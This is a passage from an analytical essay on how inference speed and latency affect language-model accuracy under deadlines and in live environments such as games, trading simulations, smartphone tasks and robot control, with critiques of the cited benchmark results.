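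It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the cases people meet, or give a good enough approximate answer. They also cite measurements in which one longer chain of reasoning beat a vote among shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks. Those comparisons gave both methods the same number of tokens. Under a deadline, both methods should get the same amount of time, and short chains running in parallel can produce many more tokens in that time than one long chain.

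### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Copies can try different routes to an answer even when they can't share one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 16 independent attempts give an 81% chance that at least one is right. But if no attempt can finish before the deadline, the success rate is zero and running more copies doesn't help. The system also has to recognise the right answer. Software tests or a proof checker can do that for some tasks. A majority vote works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

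Voting among parallel chains of reasoning often works well under a time limit. Wang and colleagues found that voting was 1.6 times faster than writing one longer chain at getting s1.1-32B to about 83% on MATH-500, although it used roughly nine times as many tokens. The extra chains added little time because all the chains shared each reading of the weights, as users in a small batch do.

Their results also show how voting across several copies compares with speeding up a single chain. At about 95 seconds, the single chain with speculative decoding scored 83.4% and one voting setup scored 79.4%. Voting led by 86.2% to 84.9% at about 160 seconds, and by 88.3% to 85.4% at about 280 seconds. More speed was better when the chains were too short to finish the work. Once they were long enough, extra attempts corrected errors that extra length did not. Combining voting with speculative decoding gave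 85.9% at 96 seconds and 92.7% at 283 seconds, better than either alone at those times.

Running extra copies adds little time only when the hardware has idle capacity. Wang and colleagues note that their findings apply to phones, personal computers and workstations, whereas a large server handling hundreds of requests has few idle arithmetic units. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a method that can reduce the computation needed by using signals from inside the model to drop unpromising chains early. With a small Qwen model on competition problems, it reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time that ordinary voting took to reach 65%.

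Leading models also do better when several copies work at once. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting coordinates four agents in parallel. It raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test. OpenAI estimates that the setting gets stronger results in less time than a single agent.

The benefit varies with the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models with budgets of millions of tokens per task. Splitting a budget among parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where a model acts in a persistent environment and later steps build on earlier ones.

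### When extra reasoning fails

A model that is still reasoning at the deadline may return nothing, which is common at small budgets. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on factual questions when the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and the study of knowledge-intensive tasks attributes the gain to the models being able to finish reasoning. Asking a model to answer in time doesn't always work. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts cases in which a model was told to finalise its answer but kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* found that some reasoning chains on AIME problems never settled on an answer, which limited accuracy at every budget.

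One safeguard is to collect provisional answers along the way. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this for measurement in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer of at most 48 tokens, while the original continued. A service with a deadline could return the latest of these answers, though it might reflect an error the model would later correct. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into chains that already had the right answer, answers taken immediately afterwards were right only 32% of the time. Chains that continued finished with the right answer 94% of the time.

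Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 88% at higher budgets on BeyondBench's easy tasks. Many published curves also fall at long budgets, but Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this decline to how the curves are made, rather than to models abandoning correct answers. The curves often average only the chains still running. If three of four chains currently have the right answer and two of those three finish, measured accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

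In the main test of a 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy among unfinished reasoning chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The fall occurred because easier problems finished and left the group, which subtracted 16.8 points, while accuracy on the chains that continued rose by 8.5. When the model already had the right answer, which was the case at 379 of the moments tested, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, with most of the losses on a few problems. Even using the correct answers to stop each chain at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only about two points overall. These were small models doing mathematics, but the results suggest that a larger token budget rarely does much harm.

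A larger reasoning budget can still be more than a model needs. McFadyen and colleagues cite a report that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks at a budget of about 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. With the same overhead and answer length as before, GPT-5.6 Sol would need 23 seconds to use that budget at 750 tokens per second and just over five minutes at 54. With a one-minute deadline, the fast service's budget of 43,750 tokens would be more than enough. McFadyen and colleagues found that much larger total budgets kept raising scores on the exam, but their models could submit new answers repeatedly and, in some runs, learn whether each one was right.

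### The Humanity's Last Exam comparison

Cerebras used the same exam to advertise Ultrafast. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol averaged 16 seconds per question and Fable 113, a seven-fold difference, at what Er calls comparable accuracy.

The models differ in more than speed, because they come from different companies and each ran in its own maker's coding software. Both used a setting called "xhigh", but that label doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. Er gives no accuracy figures. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, Fable 5 scores 55.5%, but at a higher reasoning setting and on only the 2,158 text questions. Cerebras later reported a 6.9-fold speed-up on exam questions but doesn't clearly name the slower system, so the figure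 may come from this same comparison and not from a test against standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if the two models were equally accurate, the result would show one reaching similar accuracy sooner, not higher accuracy by a deadline. If a deadline of 11 hours and 11 minutes were imposed afterwards, Fable 5, working at a steady pace, would have answered only about 360 questions. But the questions are independent, so seven copies of Fable 5 could divide the exam and finish in about 11 hours and 12 minutes, almost exactly making up for the difference in speed on the exam as a whole.

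They can't do so for a single question with its own deadline. To test this, one could run GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds with a limit of perhaps 30 seconds per question, and count unfinished answers as wrong. The standard service would have about 1,070 tokens for reasoning and the fast one 21,250. The fast service would probably score higher, given that gpt-oss-120b's score on this exam nearly tripled between its low and high reasoning settings. Er reports no such test.

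## Acting while the environment keeps changing

Traffic, prices and opponents keep changing while a model works, unlike an exam question, so a slow model may give a good answer to a situation that no longer exists.

### A reward that depends on when the action lands

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express this difference as a formula. An agent, here a model that repeatedly observes and acts, receives an observation at time t, computes for a time Δ, and acts at time t + Δ. On an ordinary task,

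total reward = sum of R(action, context at time t),

where R is a scoring rule and the context is everything the agent had seen and done when it started computing. On a latency-sensitive task,

total reward = sum of R(action, environment at time t + Δ).

A correct proof earns the same reward whether Δ is a second or an hour, but a decision to jump over an enemy earns nothing if the enemy has already arrived, even if jumping was the right choice at time t.

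Under the formula, delay is harmful only to the extent that the environment changes during Δ in ways that matter to the action. The value of faster inference therefore depends on the environment as well as the model.

### Action age

Response latency doesn't fully describe how out of date an action is. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, introduce RealtimeBench, a set of games that keep running while a model computes, and they also measure the age of each action:

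action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation.

Action age is longer than response latency when a finished response has to wait for the game's next update, or tick. In one example from Snake, the player steers a growing snake that moves one square every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, the model sees the board and chooses to turn left, which is safe from that square. The response takes 824 milliseconds, and by then tick 202 has moved the snake one square further down. The snake therefore turns left in the wrong row and dies at tick 203 by hitting a decoy, an object that looks like food.

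If the model saw the board exactly at tick 201, tick 203 came 1,333 milliseconds later. The action was therefore 1,333 milliseconds old when it took effect, although the response took only 824. For any game in which actions take effect only on ticks,

action age = tick length × (response latency ÷ tick length, rounded up).

The benefit of speed therefore comes in steps. Cutting the response time from 824 to 700 milliseconds would not have saved the snake, because the turn would still have taken effect at tick 203. A 1.25-fold speed-up, to about 660 milliseconds, would have saved it, and any further speed-up would have made no difference to this move.

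### Trading quality for speed

Kang and colleagues tested the trade-off between speed and quality in two environments. One of them, HFTBench, is a trading simulation that replays one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, second by second. Each agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, all the agents receive the same information and decide whether to trade. A simulated exchange ranks the agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. The score is the daily yield, which is the percentage change in an agent's money over the day.

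In StreetFighter, two models control opposing characters in the fighting game of the same name. Each model receives a short text description of the game, its recent moves and the moves available. Kang and colleagues played 40 matches between each pair of models. In both environments they used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

The simplest comparison is between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model. Since rounding the weights to 8 bits reduces quality only slightly, most of the difference should come from speed. In HFTBench, rounding cut the 14-billion-weight model's response time from 1,302 to 801 milliseconds and raised its daily yield from 17.2% to 23.1%. In StreetFighter, it cut the 3-billion-weight model's response time from 349 to 222 milliseconds, and the 8-bit version won 29 of 40 matches (72.5%) against the 16-bit version. Between equally good players,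 a result like this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Rounding every weight to 4 bits badly damages these models' answers, so FPX, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, uses 4 bits in some layers and 8 in the rest. It runs each layer at 16 bits and again at 4 bits on the same input, and calculates

error = size of the difference between the two outputs ÷ size of the 16-bit output.

It then ranks the layers by error and assigns 4 bits to those with the smallest errors, up to a chosen share of the layers. With 20% of the layers at 4 bits, the average is 7.2 bits. Raising the share makes the model faster and less accurate.

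| Layers at 4 bits | Trading: response time | Daily yield | StreetFighter: response time | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

The trading figures are for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the win rates are for the 3-billion-parameter model against its own 16-bit version. In both environments, an intermediate setting gives the best result. Past that point, the extra speed no longer makes up for the model's worse decisions.

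Kang and colleagues say that FPX improves the win rate "by up to 80%" and boosts the daily yield "by up to 26.52%", but both figures are totals rather than gains. An even match would give a win rate of 50%, and ordinary 8-bit rounding already gives 72.5%. FPX won three more of the 40 matches than 8-bit rounding did, which could easily be chance. Its daily yield was 3.4 percentage points higher than the 8-bit model's and 9.3 points higher than the 16-bit model's. Kang and colleagues also report only the best FPX setting for each model and task, which makes the method look better. Their results are stronger evidence for the value of speed than for the value of mixing 4-bit and 8-bit layers.

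Speed matters more in the fighting game StreetFighter than in trading. In HFTBench, the 14-billion-parameter model made money even at its slowest, 1.3 seconds per response, while the 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model responded in 0.39 seconds and lost 12.9%. Trading well requires recognising patterns in prices, and a quick but wrong trade loses money. StreetFighter involves less strategy, so a small model can choose good enough moves, and the 3-billion-parameter model did best. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was too small, even though it responded in 142 milliseconds.

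Responding in less than about 200 milliseconds gains nothing, because each move in the game takes that long to carry out. The best FPX setting responds in almost exactly 200 milliseconds, and any further rounding lowers quality without a useful gain in speed.

The trading result is weaker evidence about real markets. Faster agents do better partly because Kang and colleagues programmed the exchange to give them better prices, and they assumed the size of that advantage. The data also cover only two stocks on one day, and some of the results look noisy. The 7-billion-weight model lost 3.3% at 16 bits and 12.9% at 8 bits. Kang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to poor decisions arriving faster, but the FPX version was slightly faster than the 8-bit version and lost only 7.3%.

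### Counting time in tokens

Seconds are an awkward unit for comparing agents because the same model runs at different speeds on different hardware. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which measures time in tokens instead. The environment advances one step each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, set between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the environment applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction or standing still. Fewer tokens per step means more time pressure, because the model can compute less before the environment changes.

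The gym has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the food disappears after a while, and the growing snake can trap itself. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a scripted partner. Wen and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 is the best result they observed in each game, and ran each agent 32 times at every setting.

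They compared two kinds of agent. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which thinks for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length and chooses one move within every step. At medium difficulty, their average scores across the three games were:

| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent |
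| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The reactive agent's score doesn't change because it always finishes in time, but it does poorly on harder games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent predicted the trap, but it was still reasoning about the snake's position two steps earlier.

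The planning agent's scores also give a direct estimate of what faster inference is worth. For a given environment,

tokens per step = output speed × seconds per step,

so going from 4,000 tokens per step to 32,000 is equivalent to running the same model eight times as fast in the same game. That would raise the average score from 0.05 to 0.92. Most of the gain comes from a single doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, presumably because that is when many of R1's plans start to arrive before they are badly out of date. The next doubling adds much less.

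This calculation leaves out the wait for the first token, and the games move very slowly by human standards. DeepSeek's own service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted more than six minutes. At 750 tokens per second, the same step would take 11 seconds. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time with six minutes per step, and the planning agent again did worse than the reactive one in all three games, scoring 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and zero in Overcooked.

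R1 and V3 are different models, so the gap between the two agents isn't due only to how long they reason. Wen and colleagues addressed this by testing DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, it averaged 0.81 on the hard versions of the games when allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but less than 0.01 when allowed 4,000. With reasoning off, it scored 0.42 at every setting. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt the same model, depending on how much time the environment allows.

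Stopping the reasoning model early didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off at 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, because it usually hadn't chosen a move. Their proposed solution, AgileThinker, runs a planning model and a reactive one side by side.

### Pausing the clock

RealtimeBench tests how delay affects performance by running the same games under different clocks. A paused clock stops the game until the model acts, while a live clock keeps the game running with the model's previous action still in effect. Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times the live speed.

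The benchmark has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. A third of the tasks are for the final test, and the rest are for improving agents beforehand. Scores run from 0 to 100. An agent scores 100 if it reaches a set target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, and gets partial credit for progress towards it. Models receive a text description of the game and a list of permitted actions.

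Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol, at its medium reasoning setting, with Jev, a model that scores the permitted actions instead of writing out an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 19 seconds to respond, and Jev took 0.52 seconds.

| Clock | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

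With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in all of the six except a river shooting game. It achieved almost nothing with the clock running. Its median response in Snake took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times. Its live Snake score of 0.12 corresponds to one piece of food in ten games. Speeding up the clock barely lowered its average because its scores were already so low.

Even a 14-fold speed-up, the most that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, would leave an average response time of about 1.4 seconds, which is long enough for two moves in Snake. The live clocks are also fairly slow. For example, Temple, an obstacle-avoidance game, runs at only 30% to 70% of its original speed.

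A fast response is not enough either. Pan and colleagues tested 13 models under the live clock. Ten of them, all designed to choose between options as Jev does, responded in less than a second on average, yet their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62, the highest of any model tested. The two best, StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, took 0.82 and 0.65 seconds, longer than Jev and most of the other fast models. Once responses take less than a second, making better decisions seems to matter more than saving another few tenths of a second.

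An average response time can also be misleading, because a single slow response can end a game. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its developer promotes as fast, had a median response time of 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one response in 20 took longer than 13.6 seconds. MiMo averaged 5.95 across the six games.

### Separating delay from judgment

Under the live clock, Jev beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 12 points. That result alone doesn't reveal how much speed is worth, because the two models also differ in how well they choose. The paused scores make it possible to separate the two effects:

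| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score when paused | 43.9 | 28.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol ahead by 15.5 |
| Points lost to delay | 42.3 | 14.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol loses 27.5 more |
| Live score | 1.5 | 13.5 | Jev ahead by 12.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol makes better decisions, but its extra delay costs more than that advantage is worth. Each model's own loss is a measure of delay because its weights, instructions and tasks stay the same under both clocks. (The information about timing that the model receives does change.)

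The paused score is also a rough ceiling on what faster inference can achieve. If Jev responded instantly, it should score about 28 out of 100, so most of its gap to a perfect score would remain. GPT-6.1 Sol could gain about 42 points from speed, but only if it became so fast that the games hardly changed while it computed. Pausing didn't raise Jev's score in every game. In Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes, Jev scored 7.1 live and 6.9 paused, possibly because it schedules its flaps in advance and the game keeps executing them between responses.

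Running a game at faster speeds helps show how an agent performs between no delay and the full delay. Doubling the game's speed affects an agent much like doubling its response time, because twice as much happens before it can act. Jev scored 6.6 at double speed and 13.5 at normal speed, which suggests that cutting its response time from about a second to half a second roughly doubles its score.

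The cleanest version of this experiment adds delay to a single model. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shooting game with team and solo levels that updated every 250 milliseconds. They ran Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware and delayed its responses by up to three seconds.

| Added delay | Median response time | Game steps with a new action | Shooting accuracy | Average score |
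| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.21 s | 74% | 27% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 s | 0.46 s | 49% | 25% | 0.29 |
| 1 s | 1.21 s | 20% | 14% | 0.18 |
| 3 s | 3.21 s | 8% | 7% | 0.12 |

With the game paused, the model scored 0.37. The model was the same in every row, so the fall from 0.33 to 0.12 is due to delay alone. Conversely, a 15-fold reduction in response time can raise the score from 0.12 to 0.33. The absolute scores are modest, however. In a separate test under the same 250-millisecond clock, a simple scripted bot with no AI model scored 0.33, though against different opponents.

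Comparing different models in the same game can mislead readers about the effect of latency, because a slower model may also be more skilled. Under ROAR's 250-millisecond clock, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.44 and the small Qwen 3.5 9B scored 0.07, even though Gemini took 3.2 seconds to respond and Qwen took about 0.1 seconds. Delay cut Gemini's score to about half its paused score of 0.87, but Gemini was so much better at the game that it still scored higher than Qwen.

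In contests, a model's score depends on its opponents' delays as well as its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly in ROAR's competitive level once the clock was running, from 0.18 to 0.21, probably because the stronger models it faced did worse. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal in a war game, where reasoning models dominated the turn-based version and faster models without long reasoning prevailed in real time. This suggests that latency matters, but the ranking alone can't show how much it hurt any one model.

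Comparing a model's performance in paused and live environments has two limits. The measured loss depends on how the model was trained, and most models train in environments that wait for them. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on paused games lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure, and training under a live clock greatly reduced the loss. The measured delay may also include network travel and queuing time, as it does in RealtimeBench, and faster token generation doesn't shorten either.

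### Fewer actions and later actions

Delay can lower a score by making the agent act less often and by making each action arrive later. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects using a set of newly made games. They paused a game while the model computed, then moved it forward by the measured computing time before applying the action. They compared this with pausing the game without moving it forward afterward. They counted only the time spent inside the model, so network delays didn't affect the result.

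In SoloCraft, the agent collects and delivers items before time runs out. When the game kept running while the model responded, GPT-5.5, the slowest of the four models tested, took only eight actions per game, compared with 43 when the game paused. Its score fell from 0.252 to 0.052, but its score per action hardly changed (0.0059 with the game paused and 0.0065 with it running), so the drop came from taking fewer actions. In a game like this, doubling the number of actions should roughly double the score, so the benefit of a speed-up is easy to predict.

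In MonsterShoot, the agent must aim at moving enemies, so a late shot can miss even if the aim was right when the model chose it. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.464 to 0.056, and the other three models also did worse.

In LastStand, by contrast, the agent stands on a platform whose tiles gradually fall away. The best strategy is to stay still until its own tile is about to fall, so acting less often does little harm and may prevent fatal mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher with the delay than without it. Lin and colleagues ran only five games per model, and the scores varied a lot between games, so the improvement may be due to chance. But the result fits the reward formula, in which delay lowers the reward only slightly when the right action stays the same.

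GPT-5.5's results also show that better judgment can outweigh a slower response. In a contest to fill orders, it beat Opus 4.6 in all ten games when the clock paused while the models computed. When the clock kept running, it still won five, lost three and drew two, even though it took about 16 seconds per move and Opus 4.6 took four to seven.

### Images and everyday tasks

RealtimeBench, the gym and Kang and colleagues' tests describe the environment to the model in text. A robot or a computer-using agent often has to work from images, which take time to process. In ROAR, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a median of 1.5 seconds to respond to text alone and 3.0 seconds to text with an image of the screen. Despite the delay, adding the image raised its average score under the live clock from 0.12 to 0.18. Adding depth measurements and sound raised its score from 0.86 to 0.90 with the game paused, but left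 it at 0.18 with the clock running because the extra input slowed the model. Wang and colleagues ran these comparisons on only two of ROAR's levels, so the averages differ from those for the whole benchmark.

Everyday tasks usually change more slowly than games. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps, and time on the phone keeps passing while a model generates tokens. In one task, the model must ask colleagues who should order a cab, then order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Faster inference would use up less of the three minutes, but the model would also have to notice when they had passed.

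## Timely action without a faster large model

Pausing the clock shows how much delay lowers an agent's score, but faster inference isn't the only way to reduce that loss. A developer can keep the large model at the same speed and change when it runs, what runs beside it, or how it learns to act. If these changes recover much of the lost score, slow inference only partly explains the loss.

### Reading an unfinished plan

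AgileThinker, the method that Wen and colleagues propose for Real-Time Reasoning Gym, combines DeepSeek-R1, which plans well but too slowly, with DeepSeek-V3, which responds in time but is short-sighted. R1 reasons continuously about a series of moves, starting from a snapshot of the game. Near the end of each game step, V3 reads the current game state and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks one move before time runs out. V3's instructions describe R1's reasoning as a reference rather than an order, because the game may have changed since the snapshot. V3 can also use R1's reasoning before it is finished. In the snake game, for example, if R1 has started to explain why the nearest food leads into a trap, V3 can steer the snake away.

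When the time allowed per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of R1 alone fell almost to zero. At 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.77, the same as R1 alone with 16,000. Adding V3 therefore improved the score about as much as running R1 twice as fast. At 4,000 tokens, it improved the score as much as running R1 between two and four times as fast.

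Much of this comes from V3, which scores 0.39 alone at any of these settings. At 4,000 tokens per step, reading R1's plan adds 0.19. AgileThinker also needs more hardware because both models generate tokens at the same time.

V3's share of each step has to be long enough for it to use the plan and finish its answer, but the earlier it starts, the less of R1's reasoning is available to it. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, the best share for V3 was about 5,000 in Freeway and about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. AgileThinker's advantage also held in real time. With six minutes per step, it scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, compared with 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 for V3 alone.

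The benefit disappears when the time pressure is high enough. On the hard versions of the games, Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles. At 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the same model with reasoning off. At 4,000 it averaged 0.39, slightly below the model with reasoning off, probably because the plan was too incomplete or too old to help.

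AgileThinker also needs a planning model whose reasoning another model can read, and Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer one. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could share only finished plans. That version still did poorly in Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, scoring 0.26, though this was better than reacting alone (0.12) or planning alone (0.05).

### Acting first and checking later

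An agent can also start acting immediately and have a language model check the action while it is under way. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested their version of this approach, RRARA, in HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind. Some objects are worth five points and others one. Damage halves an object's value, and destruction reduces it to zero. The score is the value rescued as a share of the total. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so if a model takes four seconds to decide, the fire spreads for 120 frames while the agent stands still.

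In the simpler version of RRARA, fixed rules send the agent towards a nearby object almost instantly. GPT-3.5 then looks at the latest scene and either approves the target or names a better one. In the full version, a language model writes a list of objects in the order the agent should rescue them, and the agent works through the list without asking again. To decide when the list is out of date, the system calculates

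staleness = weighted sum of time passed, agent movement, changes to objects and changes to the hazard,

where changes to valuable objects count for more. When staleness reaches 0.6, the model writes a new list.

When GPT-5 chose every action itself, it scored 0.48 if the simulator waited for its decisions and 0.21 if the simulator didn't. It took four seconds per decision, spent two thirds of its time waiting and completed nine actions per episode. The full version of RRARA, which used a much weaker model in a better arrangement, completed 25 actions and scored 0.44, close to GPT-5's score when the simulator waited.

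Zheng and colleagues compare RRARA's 0.44 with 0.25 for the best ordinary language-model agent, which also used GPT-3.5. That comparison overstates the benefit of RRARA's arrangement, because its GPT-3.5 had first learned from 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5. The same training raised the ordinary agent to 0.35, so the arrangement itself probably accounts for only about 0.09 of the 0.19 gain. HAZARD's rule that an agent stands still while it thinks also exaggerates the harm of delay, since a real robot could keep walking towards its last target.

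### Moving while computing the next movement

Robots face the same problem on a scale of milliseconds. Physical Intelligence's robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The arms need a new command every 20 milliseconds, but the company's π0.5 model takes 76 milliseconds to run on a desktop GPU, so it can't make a fresh decision for every command.

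The model therefore produces commands in chunks of 50, enough for one second. Usually the robot carries out the first 25, stops, and waits for the next chunk. The pauses waste time, and Physical Intelligence points out that they also change the robot's motion in a way the model doesn't account for. Computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving removes the pauses, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them jerks the arm violently.

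Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a method called real-time chunking:

1. Partway through a chunk, the system takes a new observation and starts computing the next chunk while the arm keeps moving.
2. It estimates from recent delays how many commands the arm will carry out before the new chunk is ready. A delay of 120 milliseconds, for example, is six commands.
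3. It copies those commands from the old chunk into the start of the new one and freezes them, because the arm will already have carried them out.
4. It fills in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Commands just after the frozen ones have to stay close to the old plan, and later ones are increasingly free to respond to the new observation.
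5. The arm switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

These extra calculations slow the model from 76 milliseconds to 97. Network and image handling bring the total delay to 109 milliseconds on a stationary robot and 139 on a mobile one. Black and colleagues then deliberately added another 100 or 200 milliseconds. They ran 480 trials of six tasks, including folding a shirt, plugging in an Ethernet cable and lighting a candle with a match, and measured how much of each task the robot completed per unit of time.

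Real-time chunking did equally well at every delay, while the stop-and-wait method got steadily worse. Two methods that average the old and new chunks made the arms shake enough at the longer delays to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the stop-and-wait method's time, so it also made fewer mistakes. In match-lighting, the only task that allowed no second attempt, real-time chunking succeeded clearly more often.

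An extra 200 milliseconds of delay did not measurably hurt the robot's performance on these tasks, so a model that was 200 milliseconds faster would probably have helped little. The slower computation gave the better result because the arm never had to wait for it.

The frozen commands may take up at most half the chunk, so with one-second chunks the method can hide a delay of up to half a second. The arm can't respond to anything new while it carries out those commands. This does little harm when the arm is folding a shirt, which stays where it is. In simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, performance always improved when the system replanned more often, which faster inference makes possible.

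Training can prepare a robot for delay too. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulate the delay during training, which removes the extra computation when the robot runs. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* identifies another reason why simply overlapping the chunks fails, which is that the chunk in progress may no longer fit what the robot currently sees. The paper proposes training the model to correct for this mismatch.

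### Instructions written between games

The slow model doesn't have to run during the action. In TORSI, a method that Pan and colleagues tested on RealtimeBench, GPT-6.1 Sol teaches between games, while Jev, the much faster decision model, plays alone.

Jev first plays a set of practice games in real time. GPT-6.1 Sol studies Jev's failures, returns to saved positions, and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed. It then drafts general instructions based on what works, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before trying to jump again. Jev tries the draft in real time, and GPT-6.1 Sol revises it. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on a separate set of games.

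Two rounds of this raised Jev's live score from 13.51 to 24.19 on games it hadn't practised. It improved in all six types of game, most in the river shooting game, where its score rose from 8.6 to 24.9. The process cost $24.39, and Jev makes no further calls to GPT-6.1 Sol while it plays.

The gain of 10.7 points with TORSI equals 72% of the 14.8 points Jev lost to delay, but TORSI may not have recovered that much of the loss. Some instructions help with timing, but others may simply make Jev a better player, and those would have raised its paused score too.

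The gains depended on practice. When the teacher, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote instructions from Jev's failures alone, Jev scored 13.1 after one round, no better than before. Jev scored 14.1 when only the teacher practised, 13.1 when only Jev did, and 19.4 when both did. Pan and colleagues didn't hold the total amount of practice constant, so the combined version may also have had more of it.

The instructions partly carried over to other models. They raised the average of StartLux 4B, a small decision model, from 12.2 to 25.1, although about four fifths of that gain came from the obstacle game Temple. The average of the larger StartLux 27B rose from 16.6 to 20.4, but the model got worse at Temple and Tetris.

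### Turning a skill into code

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, go a step further and have the large model write a program that then runs without any model. They describe an agent's performance in real time as

J = C − Λ,

where C is how well it would do if time didn't matter and Λ is what it loses to delay. For a teacher T and a student S,

J(T) − J(S) = [C(T) − C(S)] − [Λ(T) − Λ(S)].

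The student does better than the teacher in real time if the teacher's extra loss from delay is larger than its advantage in skill. Jev beat GPT-6.1 Sol in the same way under RealtimeBench's live clock.

The equation follows directly from the definition of J. It gives the condition for a weaker but faster student to win, but doesn't prove that any program will meet it. Zheng, Ren and He present it as a theoretical demonstration that the trade-off between good decisions and fast ones isn't fundamental, which is more than it shows.

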